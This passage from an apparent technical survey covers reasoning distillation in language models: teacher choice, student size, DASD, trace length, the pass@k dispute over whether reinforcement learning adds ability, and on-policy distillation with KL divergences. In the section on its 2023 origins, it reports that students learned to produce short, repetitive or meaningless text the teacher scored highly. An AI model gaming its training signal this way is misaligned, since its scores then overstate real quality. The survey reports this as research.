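QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen family, is about a twentieth of R1's size and scores lower on average. R1 leads it by 9 points on a programming test, 8 on GPQA and 23 on JEEBench, which is based on an Indian entrance exam. Those leads are mostly in code and science, so QwQ may not be weaker in pure mathematics. The student is also a Qwen model, which may make QwQ's text easier for it to learn from.

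*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across many pairs of teachers and students. Neither size nor model family reliably predicted the best teacher. QwQ-32B was often a better teacher than models with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Results were poor when R1 taught Qwen2.5-3B and when the small Qwen3-4B-Thinking taught Qwen3-14B. Traces from OpenAI's open gpt-oss models often gave worse results with students from other families.

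*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports experiments with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 in which the advantages of a stronger teacher could outweigh any mismatch with the student. One major advantage is more usable training data. The paper recommends first checking that distillation improves the student at all, then choosing the better teacher if the candidates differ substantially. This is compatible with the QwQ result because QwQ and R1 are both strong. A mismatch probably matters most when the teachers are close in ability or the student is very weak.

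A correct trace may also suit one student model and not another. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures this by giving a student part of a correct trace and recording how often it can finish the solution. If the student still fails when given most of the trace, it probably cannot use those steps.

Developers can also adapt the teacher. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) describes training a teacher to write more like its Qwen student before distillation. Training the teacher to match the student's probabilities raised the student's accuracy from 30.2% to 38.5%, but with more of this training the teacher learned the student's errors and its own accuracy collapsed. Adapting the teacher with reinforcement learning raised the student's accuracy less, to 33.1%.

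### When the student is too small

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested how a student model's size affects what it can learn. They fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama chat models on solutions to the MATH training questions. One comparison was between long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other was between short solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher and short solutions from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. They used only questions that both teachers had answered correctly. The table gives the students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

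| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
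| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5% | 33.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 31.5% | 25.6% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2% | 54.3% | 57.6% | 53.3% |

Student models with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. The advantage of long traces grew steadily with size among the Qwen students, reaching 13.7 points at 32 billion parameters, but stayed at about 4 points for Llama even at 70 billion. Only students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer did worse with the larger teacher. Two of the five tests have just 30 and 40 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

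Li and colleagues improved the small students' results by mixing one part long traces with four parts short ones. Qwen2.5-3B reached 45.9% with this mixture, better than with either kind alone, and Llama 3.2 3B reached 35.1%. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion worked about as well. After training on long traces alone, the Qwen student averaged 3,385 tokens per answer and sometimes repeated itself without stopping. With the mixture of long and short traces, it averaged 1,249 tokens and still tried alternative approaches.

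The repetition may come partly from Li and colleagues' choice to always take the model's most likely next token in tests, which DeepSeek had found makes models with long outputs repeat themselves more. Their training set was also small, with at most 7,500 questions. DeepSeek's 1.5B student solved 28.9% of AIME 2024 after training on long traces, but it had 800,000 training examples and started from a model with extra mathematical pretraining. Li and colleagues also found that long traces were less of a disadvantage for models with such pretraining. Long traces can therefore help some small students, though a general-purpose one with little data seems better off with mostly short solutions. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites later work in which adding even a small amount of long-trace data sharply reduced small students' performance.

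### Olmo 3

Nearly all these experiments used Qwen students, whose pretraining data is not public. A student may learn quickly from long traces because its pretraining data already included many similar ones. *Olmo 3* (December 2025) introduced models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and its developers published the training data, intermediate versions and final weights. Olmo 3 Think 32B came close to Qwen3-32B on the Olmo developers' reasoning tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Researchers can compare Olmo 3 before and after each training stage to measure what the stage added, which they cannot do for Qwen3-32B because its base model is not public.

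### DASD-4B-Thinking and the faults of plain fine-tuning

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, argued that developers had concentrated on filtering the teacher's text and paid too little attention to what the student learns from it. In principle, a student should match the teacher's distribution over whole responses, which means minimising

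$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{y} p_T(y \mid x)\, \log p_S(y \mid x),$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to response $y$. The sum covers every response the teacher could write, so developers replace it with a few samples. Yan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba Cloud, identified three problems with this shortcut and proposed a remedy for each.

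A few samples cover only a small part of what the teacher can do. Sampling at a higher temperature covers more of it, but the more varied text is harder for the student to learn. Yan and colleagues therefore trained the student first on responses sampled at a temperature of 0.6, then on responses sampled at 1.0.

Fine-tuning can also push the student away from the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.6. If that token happens to appear in the sample, fine-tuning raises the student's 0.6 still further, although matching the teacher would mean lowering it. To avoid this, Yan and colleagues favoured responses with many sentences that the teacher found much more likely than the student did. They measured the probability of a sentence with $n$ tokens as the geometric mean

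$$\left( \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right)^{1/n}.$$

This requires only the teacher's probabilities for the tokens it generated, which many closed services provide. The comparison is by sentence, so the two models can also use different tokenizers.

The remaining problem is exposure bias. During training, the student continues the teacher's text, but in use it continues its own, and early mistakes can lead it into situations it has never seen. When the student rewrote answers from its own training set, its versions were often more than 1.5 times as long as the teacher's, especially for long answers. Yan and colleagues cut such answers off at a random point, had the teacher finish them, and trained the student on the result. This is a step towards on-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades text the student has written.

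They tested these remedies on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with mathematics traces from gpt-oss-120b.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 random samples at temperature 0.6 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| 50,000 random samples at temperature 1.0 | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| 100,000 random samples at temperature 1.0 | 83.1% | 78.9% |
| 50,000 at 0.6, then 50,000 at 1.0 | 85.2% | 81.3% |
| 50,000 selected samples at 0.6 | 83.3% | 74.2% |
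| 50,000 selected samples at 1.0 | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| 50,000 selected samples at 0.6, then 7,700 answers finished by the teacher | 83.3% | 74.8% |

Going from low to high temperature scored 2.1 and 2.4 points higher than using the same number of high-temperature samples, and selecting samples added between 1.6 and 3.1 points. Each gain is worth less than one question on a 30-question exam, but both methods improved scores on both exams and mostly did so with a second teacher. The evidence that the remedy for exposure bias works is much weaker, since it changed nothing on AIME 2024 and added 0.6 points on AIME 2025.

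The final model, DASD-4B-Thinking, was trained on 448,000 examples and scored 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025. Qwen's own reasoning model of the same size scores 81.3% on the 2025 exam. OpenThinker3-7B had scored 30 points lower than DASD-4B-Thinking on that exam, despite being larger and training on almost three times as many examples. Most of that difference probably comes from DASD's newer student and teacher, because the same student reached 71.9% with just 50,000 random samples.

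DASD also complicates the advice on choosing a teacher. Its teacher was from the gpt-oss family, whose models had often been poor teachers for students from other families, but it worked well here even with random samples. DASD's selection method also favours text to which the student assigns low probability, whereas much of the work on small students recommends text close to what they already write. A good example presumably has to contain something new that the student can still learn, and a strong 4B model from 2025 can learn more than a 3B model from 2024.

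### Inherited length

Long traces increase the compute needed for every answer. On competition problems from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, while GPT-4o generated 711 tokens in all. R1 adjusts to difficulty, using under 7,000 tokens on the easier problems and over 18,000 on the hardest, but DeepSeek acknowledges that it still reasons too much about simple questions. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy tends to rise with reasoning length, peak and then fall.

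Student models can learn from their teachers to reason at length. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes tests with Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long trace. Each model was its own teacher, and in that role it received extra information about the solution. When the teacher wrote long traces, the student's answers became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long even with its reasoning mode switched off. The student's accuracy with the mode off rose because it was still reasoning at length, and the extra information contributed little.

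Long reasoning can spread between models even if the student never trains on the teacher's text. In *Muted Distillation* (2026), a teacher continued a student's unfinished reasoning. The more of this reasoning the teacher received, the longer the complete trace became, and the teacher roughly doubled the probability it gave to words such as "wait" and "actually".

Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, trained models to answer after less reasoning. A frozen copy of the model generates a full trace and an answer. The student receives only the beginning of that trace, cut at a random point, and learns to assign the same probabilities to the answer as the frozen copy does given the full trace. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy before and after this training, with different limits on the number of reasoning tokens.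 Dolci Math, the hardest of the three sets, comes from the Olmo 3 project.

| Test | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.7% → 86.3% | 91.6% → 93.0% | 94.5% → 93.6% |
| MATH-500 | 26.0% → 35.2% | 67.0% → 76.0% | 91.4% → 91.2% |
| Dolci Math | 9.9% → 13.2% | 13.2% → 17.2% | 34.2% → 24.2% |

The models also wrote shorter traces when no limit cut them off, although the training did not directly reward this. Much of the original length was therefore unnecessary on GSM8K and MATH-500. But Qwen3-4B lost 10 points on Dolci Math at the highest limit, presumably because it had learned to stop too early on problems that need long reasoning. The effect also depends on the model. On MATH-500 at the highest limit, Qwen3-4B gained nothing, while Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a Microsoft model of about the same size, gained 13 points.

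Shortening answers can also reduce accuracy in other ways. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports experiments in which the teacher was a copy of the model with a worked solution in its prompt. The teacher's answers became much shorter, and its pass@k stayed high or improved. The student's answers also became shorter, but its pass@k improved less, and it stayed flat or fell when the student was allowed to reason at length. Giving the teacher a brief hint instead of the full solution shortened the student's answers less and preserved more of its accuracy.

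## Whether training adds ability or draws out what the base model has

A thousand reasoning traces can turn an ordinary chat model into one that solves half the questions on a hard competition exam. A model could hardly learn that much mathematics from so few examples, and in 2025 researchers began to dispute whether such training teaches anything new. Some hold that pretraining supplies the ability and later training only makes it reliable. Gudibande and colleagues had argued this about chatbots in 2023, and the Xwin-Math paper about LLaMA-2 in 2024. Others hold that training can also give a model abilities its base model lacked.

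### A thousand examples or fewer

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had a closed Gemini model write a reasoning trace for each. They took 384 examples directly from sources they trusted. For the rest, they discarded badly formatted questions and any that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already solve. They then sampled across subject areas, favouring questions with long traces, until they had 1,000 examples.

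Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500. Budget forcing raised the AIME score to 56.7% without further training. In this technique, a program replaced the marker that ends the model's reasoning with the word "Wait", which often led the model to find a mistake.

A grading model judged only 53.6% of the traces correct. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, one question more than training on the chosen 1,000, while 1,000 examples picked at random gave 36.7%. These comparisons are imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the full set runs from 13 points worse than the chosen 1,000 to 20 points better. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had seen so much reasoning in pretraining that the ability was "already present" and fine-tuning activated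 it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates the claim, describing reasoning ability as latent in the pretrained weights.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 800 examples with much harder questions. They started from tens of millions of problems and dropped those that a small mathematics model solved within four attempts. They then kept only the problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved in one to three of 32 attempts, which left 2,125. Three reasoning models wrote the solutions. A program scored these by their length and by how often they used words such as "verify", "perhaps" and "therefore", and the 800 highest-scoring examples became the training set.

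Ye and colleagues found that 15 passes over this set raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score from 16.5% to 63.3% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 95.6% on MATH-500. Their AIME score for the untrained model is 10 points below the one Muennighoff and colleagues reported, so the gains in the two studies are not directly comparable. An earlier version of LIMO, trained on 817 examples, scored 44.6% on the newly released AIME 2025, according to the project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025).

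In the most useful experiment for this dispute, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two models of the same size and design on the 817 examples. The older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, scored only 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 57.1% and 94.8%. The newer model's pretraining data was much better in mathematics and code, so most of LIMO's performance evidently depends on what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

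However, DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored higher, with 72.6% on AIME 2024. The figure of 800 examples also understates the amount of training, because one trace can run to 16,000 tokens and the model trained on each trace 15 times.

### Wrong numbers and scrambled steps

If fine-tuning only draws out existing ability, the mathematical content of the traces should matter little. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They damaged 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview in various ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. For one version, they instead used the same number of traces with wrong final answers. The scores are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

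| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| none (the original model) | 56.7% |
| correct and unchanged | 66.3% |
| wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| all digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| all phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| all steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |
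| all steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

A model that improves after training on traces full of wrong calculations cannot be learning its arithmetic from them. It seems to learn how to organise a long solution, with checks and changes of approach in a sensible order. When the traces had these steps in random order, the student copied them without regard to their purpose, and more than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

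Li and colleagues slightly overstated their conclusion that structure matters and the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Training on correct traces added only 9.6 points. Training on wrong answers lost a third of that gain, and corrupting 70% of the digits lost almost half. Differences of this size are uncertain because AIME and AMC are small tests, but scrambling the steps did far more damage.

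They also compared the fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning, which got several attempts per question and were credited if any attempt was correct. The fine-tuned models did about as well as the originals did with 2 to 16 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved under 10% of OlympiadBench even with eight attempts, barely improved with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seemed to help most where the model could already find the answer by trying repeatedly.

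### The pass@k test

Comparing models over many attempts became the main test in the dispute. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over all questions. Suppose model A has a 90% chance per attempt of solving each of 60% of the questions and never solves the rest, while model B has a 10% chance per attempt on every question.

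| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 10% |
| 8 | 60% | 57% |
| 9 | 60% | 61% |
| 64 | 60% | 99.9% |

Model A is far better on the first attempt, but it gains almost nothing from more attempts, and model B overtakes it at the ninth. If A were a trained version of B, training would have made it reliable on 60% of the questions and unable to answer the other 40%. A model that had gained new abilities and kept its old ones would stay ahead of B however many attempts both were allowed.

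### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program marks each answer right or wrong. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other groups had trained with RLVR, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per question. The trained models did clearly better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar on programming and visual problems.

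On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, and found them about as predictable as the base model's own most typical solutions. They concluded that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning, although the predictability check covered only two questions.

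They then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO and tracked its scores. They kept the 821 Omni-MATH questions in the table out of training.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

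With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model falls further behind the base model as training continues, and by step 450 the gap is hard to attribute to noise. At step 150, the gap is within the noise on Omni-MATH, and the trained model is slightly ahead on MATH-500. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six beat the base model at pass@256 on MATH-500, and three did on the Omni-MATH test, by very small margins. Their data therefore give more support to the claim that this training adds little when a model has many attempts than to the claim that it always narrows what a model can solve.

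Distillation gave a different result, with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scoring well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the solutions. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model itself writes, and text far from its usual output is nearly always wrong. A teacher's traces can contain approaches that the student would never have tried.

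### When distillation extends ability

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, looked for the cause question by question. They sampled 256 solutions to each MATH-500 question from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from about 61% to 74%, while the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) went from 97.2% to 97.0%. Of the 78 questions the base model had solved in a quarter to a half of its attempts, 83% were solved more than half the time after training. But of the 18 questions it had solved only one to four times in 256, three were never solved after training and 11 were still solved that rarely.

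GRPO makes this likely. If the model solves a question once in 100 attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time, and the question then contributes nothing to the update. The updates come mostly from easier questions, and they can incidentally make the rare correct solution even rarer.

To separate a teacher's way of reasoning from its knowledge, Kim and colleagues trained a student on QwQ-32B's solutions to only those MATH training questions that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. The student improved from 60% to 68% on MATH-500, but the base model caught up when given many attempts. As in reinforcement learning, the student also stopped solving some questions that the base model had seldom solved. It failed every attempt at seven of these 18 questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DeepSeek's student from the same base model, failed every attempt at only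 two. On AIME 2025, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached 70.0% at pass@256 and the base model reached 56.7%. Another 256 attempts did not raise the base model's score.

Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation extends a model's ability only when it brings in new knowledge. Their experiment shows that distillation can fail to extend ability, but the reason is less clear. DeepSeek's student trained on 800,000 examples, while theirs trained on at most 30,000. DeepSeek's set presumably included many questions that the base model could not solve, and practice on those might help without adding facts. The lead on AIME 2025 is four questions.

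Results from Llama 3.1 8B give some support to the idea that training on a large set of traces can add ability. The model gained little from Li and colleagues' 17,000 traces, but DeepSeek's version, trained on 800,000, solved 50.4% of AIME 2024. If the small gain from Li's traces means that the model had little ability to draw out, DeepSeek's training must have added some.

Another of Kim and colleagues' results is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only selects solutions the base model already writes. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct solutions raised its test score from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on correct solutions from the reinforcement-trained model raised the score to 74.2%, close to that model's own 74.8%. They inferred that reinforcement learning had produced better solutions than the base model could write. Alternatively, the base model may have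 written good solutions so rarely that a random selection of eight correct ones per question would contain few of them.

The two models also differ in how often their most common answer is correct, which pass@k does not measure. By majority vote over 256 attempts, the base model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 and the trained model 80.8%. The base model could produce the right answer to nearly every question, but it often produced a wrong answer more frequently.

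### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of the questions. A language model does not guess in this way, but a single correct answer in that many attempts is poor evidence that the model can solve the problem.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with a reinforcement-trained version on five mathematics benchmarks and reports different results from ordinary pass@k, because the base model often reached correct answers by flawed reasoning. A language model with 8 billion parameters checked each solution several times. Even GPT-4o has done poorly at spotting such flaws, so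 the exact scores deserve some caution.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions that reached correct answers on the hardest GSM8K questions the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. For 24 of the base model's 25 questions, at least one solution was sound. On AIME 2024, after removing questions whose answers were easy to guess, they found a sound solution for five of six. These findings are compatible with frequent flawed reasoning, because pass@k requires only one good attempt.

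This kind of reading is itself error-prone. One AIME solution that Yue and colleagues print as an example of correct reasoning by the base model contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model uses a valid formula, but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The difference between the two totals is still 1,119, so the final answer, 73, is correct. A strict grader would reject the solution even though its method is clearly right.

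### Longer training

Yue and colleagues trained for at most 450 steps and left open whether larger-scale training could surpass the base model. In *ProRL*, an NVIDIA project, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report that prolonged reinforcement learning uncovers strategies that the base model does not find even with extensive sampling.

According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of training steps, and the model stagnated or began to get worse. The follow-up method, BroRL, increases the number of attempts at each question instead of the number of steps. Yue and colleagues had seen a small benefit from raising attempts per question from 8 to 32, though the base model still scored higher at large k. In their runs, longer training lowered pass@256, so the number of steps alone cannot explain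 why the two groups disagree.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests that models gain the ability to solve some questions during training while losing it for others. A noticeable share of the questions that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model stopped solving a growing number of other questions, so the gain was not visible in the overall pass@256. When training used only questions on which all eight initial attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

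Some of that movement would occur by chance. If a model solves a question 0.3% of the time, it has a 46% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts and a 54% chance of solving the question at least once in the next 256. The trained model should therefore be compared with a second set of attempts by the untrained model. A higher overall pass@256 is less open to this objection.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur on questions the base model rarely solves. During training, the model can settle on a wrong approach before it samples the rare correct one. The paper proposes a remedy to preserve these correct solutions but doesn't claim that it finds new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 scores for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. But before reinforcement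 learning begins, a teacher helps with questions near or beyond the model's limit, so the new ability may come from the teacher.

### What a base model has already seen

The base models in these experiments had seen a great deal of worked mathematics. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B sometimes checked its own work. In its solution to the town problem, it first calculated a negative number of residents, noted that this was impossible, and tried again. If Qwen's pretraining text already contained similar traces, part of the teaching took place then, and fine-tuning added little mainly because of what these base models had already learned.

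The older Qwen1.5's poor results with the LIMO examples fit this explanation. Test questions that leaked into Qwen2.5's pretraining data could distort the comparison further, since a memorised answer is likely to appear at least once in 1,024 attempts.

### What would decide between the views

Both sides could be describing the same process. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves abilities the model already has, and that this is enough for it to solve new problems. As with Xwin-Math, gains in accuracy per step compound over a long solution. With 70% accuracy per step, a model completes a 20-step solution 0.08% of the time, and 256 attempts will probably all fail. With 90% accuracy per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. On a pass@256 test, this would look like a new ability, though the model has learned no new kind of step.

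*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changes the distribution of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This favours the view that training draws out existing ability, at least for arithmetic.

A better test would use newly written questions, reinforcement learning without a teacher, and a base model such as Olmo 3, whose training data is public. Suppose the base model fails a question in all of 10,000 attempts, which puts its success rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. If the trained model then solves that question half the time by sound reasoning, training has done more than favour solutions the base model was already likely to write.

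Researchers could test whether training has added a new kind of step by giving the base model the trained model's solution up to each step and recording how often it continues correctly. If the base model gets every step right fairly often, training has made the model reliable at chaining together skills it already had. If the base model almost never gets one of the steps right, even when given all the earlier ones, the trained model has learned something that the base model could not do.

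## Teachers that grade the student's own attempts, from late 2025

A student that trains only on a teacher's solutions never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Yan and colleagues tried to reduce this exposure bias by having the teacher finish the student's answers. On-policy distillation addresses it more directly by having the student write the whole solution and the teacher grade every token.

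The problem should get worse as answers get longer, and a modern reasoning trace can run to about 15,000 tokens. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) measured the extra error that comes from a model continuing its own text, using a GPT-2 student with 125 million parameters. With ordinary distillation, this error kept growing as the student wrote. With on-policy distillation, it was much smaller and stopped growing after about 150 tokens.

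### One training step

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) made the method popular with a simple version. Each step runs as follows.

1. The student writes solutions to a batch of questions, choosing its tokens at random according to their probabilities.
2. The teacher processes each solution in a single pass and gives the probability that it would have assigned to each of the student's tokens.
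3. A program scores each token by subtracting the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student then writes the next batch.

The method needs no answer key, and it saves a lot of computation because the teacher generates no text. The teacher can grade the beginning of a solution, so the student does not have to finish it.

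In one example, the student was asked how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. Reinforcement learning with an answer key would have marked the whole solution wrong without locating the mistake.

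### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only if they are identical. It depends on which distribution comes first. If the teacher gives token $k$ the probability $p_T(k)$ and the student gives it $p_S(k)$, the forward and reverse forms are

$$\text{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_k p_T(k) \log \frac{p_T(k)}{p_S(k)}, \qquad \text{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_k p_S(k) \log \frac{p_S(k)}{p_T(k)}.$$

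The forward form averages over the teacher's choices, so developers can estimate it from text the teacher has written. Supervised fine-tuning on that text minimises it. The reverse form averages over the student's choices, so developers need the student's text and the teacher's probabilities for that text to estimate it.

Suppose a solution to the cookie problem has reached "4 batches of 2 make 8" and the next token can only be "dozen", which is right, or "cookies", which is wrong. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The table compares two students whose probabilities differ from the teacher's.

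| Student | "dozen" | "cookies" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| broad | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.116 | 0.154 |

Forward KL favours the broad student because it penalises giving too little probability to something the teacher sometimes writes. Reverse KL penalises writing things the teacher rarely writes, so it favours the narrow student. The narrow student is clearly better for mathematics here, since the broad one makes the mistake three times in ten.

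When the broad student writes "dozen", the token's score is log(0.9/0.7), or +0.25. When it writes "cookies", the score is log(0.1/0.3), or −1.10. The average score, weighted by how often the student writes each token, is −0.154, the negative of the reverse KL. The teacher also grades what the student writes after "8 cookies", so the student practices recovering from the mistake.

A student that matched its teacher exactly would score zero on both measures, so the choice between them matters when the student is too small to do that. Reverse KL then pushes the student toward the teacher's most likely responses, which makes its own responses less varied. It is also hard to teach the student anything it never writes this way, because the teacher grades only what the student produces. Developers therefore usually start with ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions.

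### Origins in 2023

Two groups introduced this kind of training for language models in June 2023. Gu and colleagues used reverse KL on general instructions, with students of up to 7 billion parameters. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, presented a more general method called GKD, which can use either form of KL and mix the student's text with a fixed dataset. They took the idea from robotics and other work on imitation, in which a learner acts and an expert then labels the situations the learner reached.

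Agarwal and colleagues tested GKD on GSM8K with T5 models. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and solved 27.9% of the problems, while a student with 250 million solved 10.2% before distillation. Training only on the student's own solutions worked better than training on a fixed set of solutions or a mixture of the two. The gain, averaged over three student sizes, was 1.9 times as large as with older distillation methods. Forward KL also did well, so at least on GSM8K, using the student's own text may matter more than the direction of the divergence.

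Gu and colleagues found that their students learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless text to which the teacher gave high probability, a problem that later accounts tend to leave out. They fixed this by letting the teacher influence some of the sampled tokens and by correcting for length. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher gives the text high probability. The earlier result shows that such text can still be bad, though this is probably much rarer with a modern teacher and a student that already writes sensible solutions.

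### Qwen3's comparison with reinforcement learning

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using on-policy distillation to train the smaller Qwen3 models. Each student first trained on text from larger Qwen3 models, then learned to match the probabilities of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B on the student's own answers. The report compares this second phase with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model and using only mathematics and programming questions. Pass@64 scores are in brackets.

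| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher's text only | 55.0% (90.0%) | 42.8% (83.3%) | 92.4% | not reported |
| then reinforcement learning | 67.6% (90.0%) | 55.5% (83.3%) | 94.8% | 17,920 |
| then on-policy distillation | 74.4% (93.3%) | 65.5% (86.7%) | 97.0% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored 7 to 10 points higher on the two exams with a tenth of the GPU-hours, not counting those used to train the teacher. The developers also concluded from the pass@64 scores that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve, while reinforcement learning does not. Yue and colleagues made the same claim about distillation from text, but the evidence here is one extra question on each exam.

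### Thinking Machines Lab's experiments

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce this result on Qwen3-8B-Base. It first fine-tuned the model to 60% on AIME 2024, using 400,000 examples from the OpenThoughts project with reasoning traces generated by QwQ-32B. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. The lab used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B, but calculated the published compute figures as if it had used the larger model.

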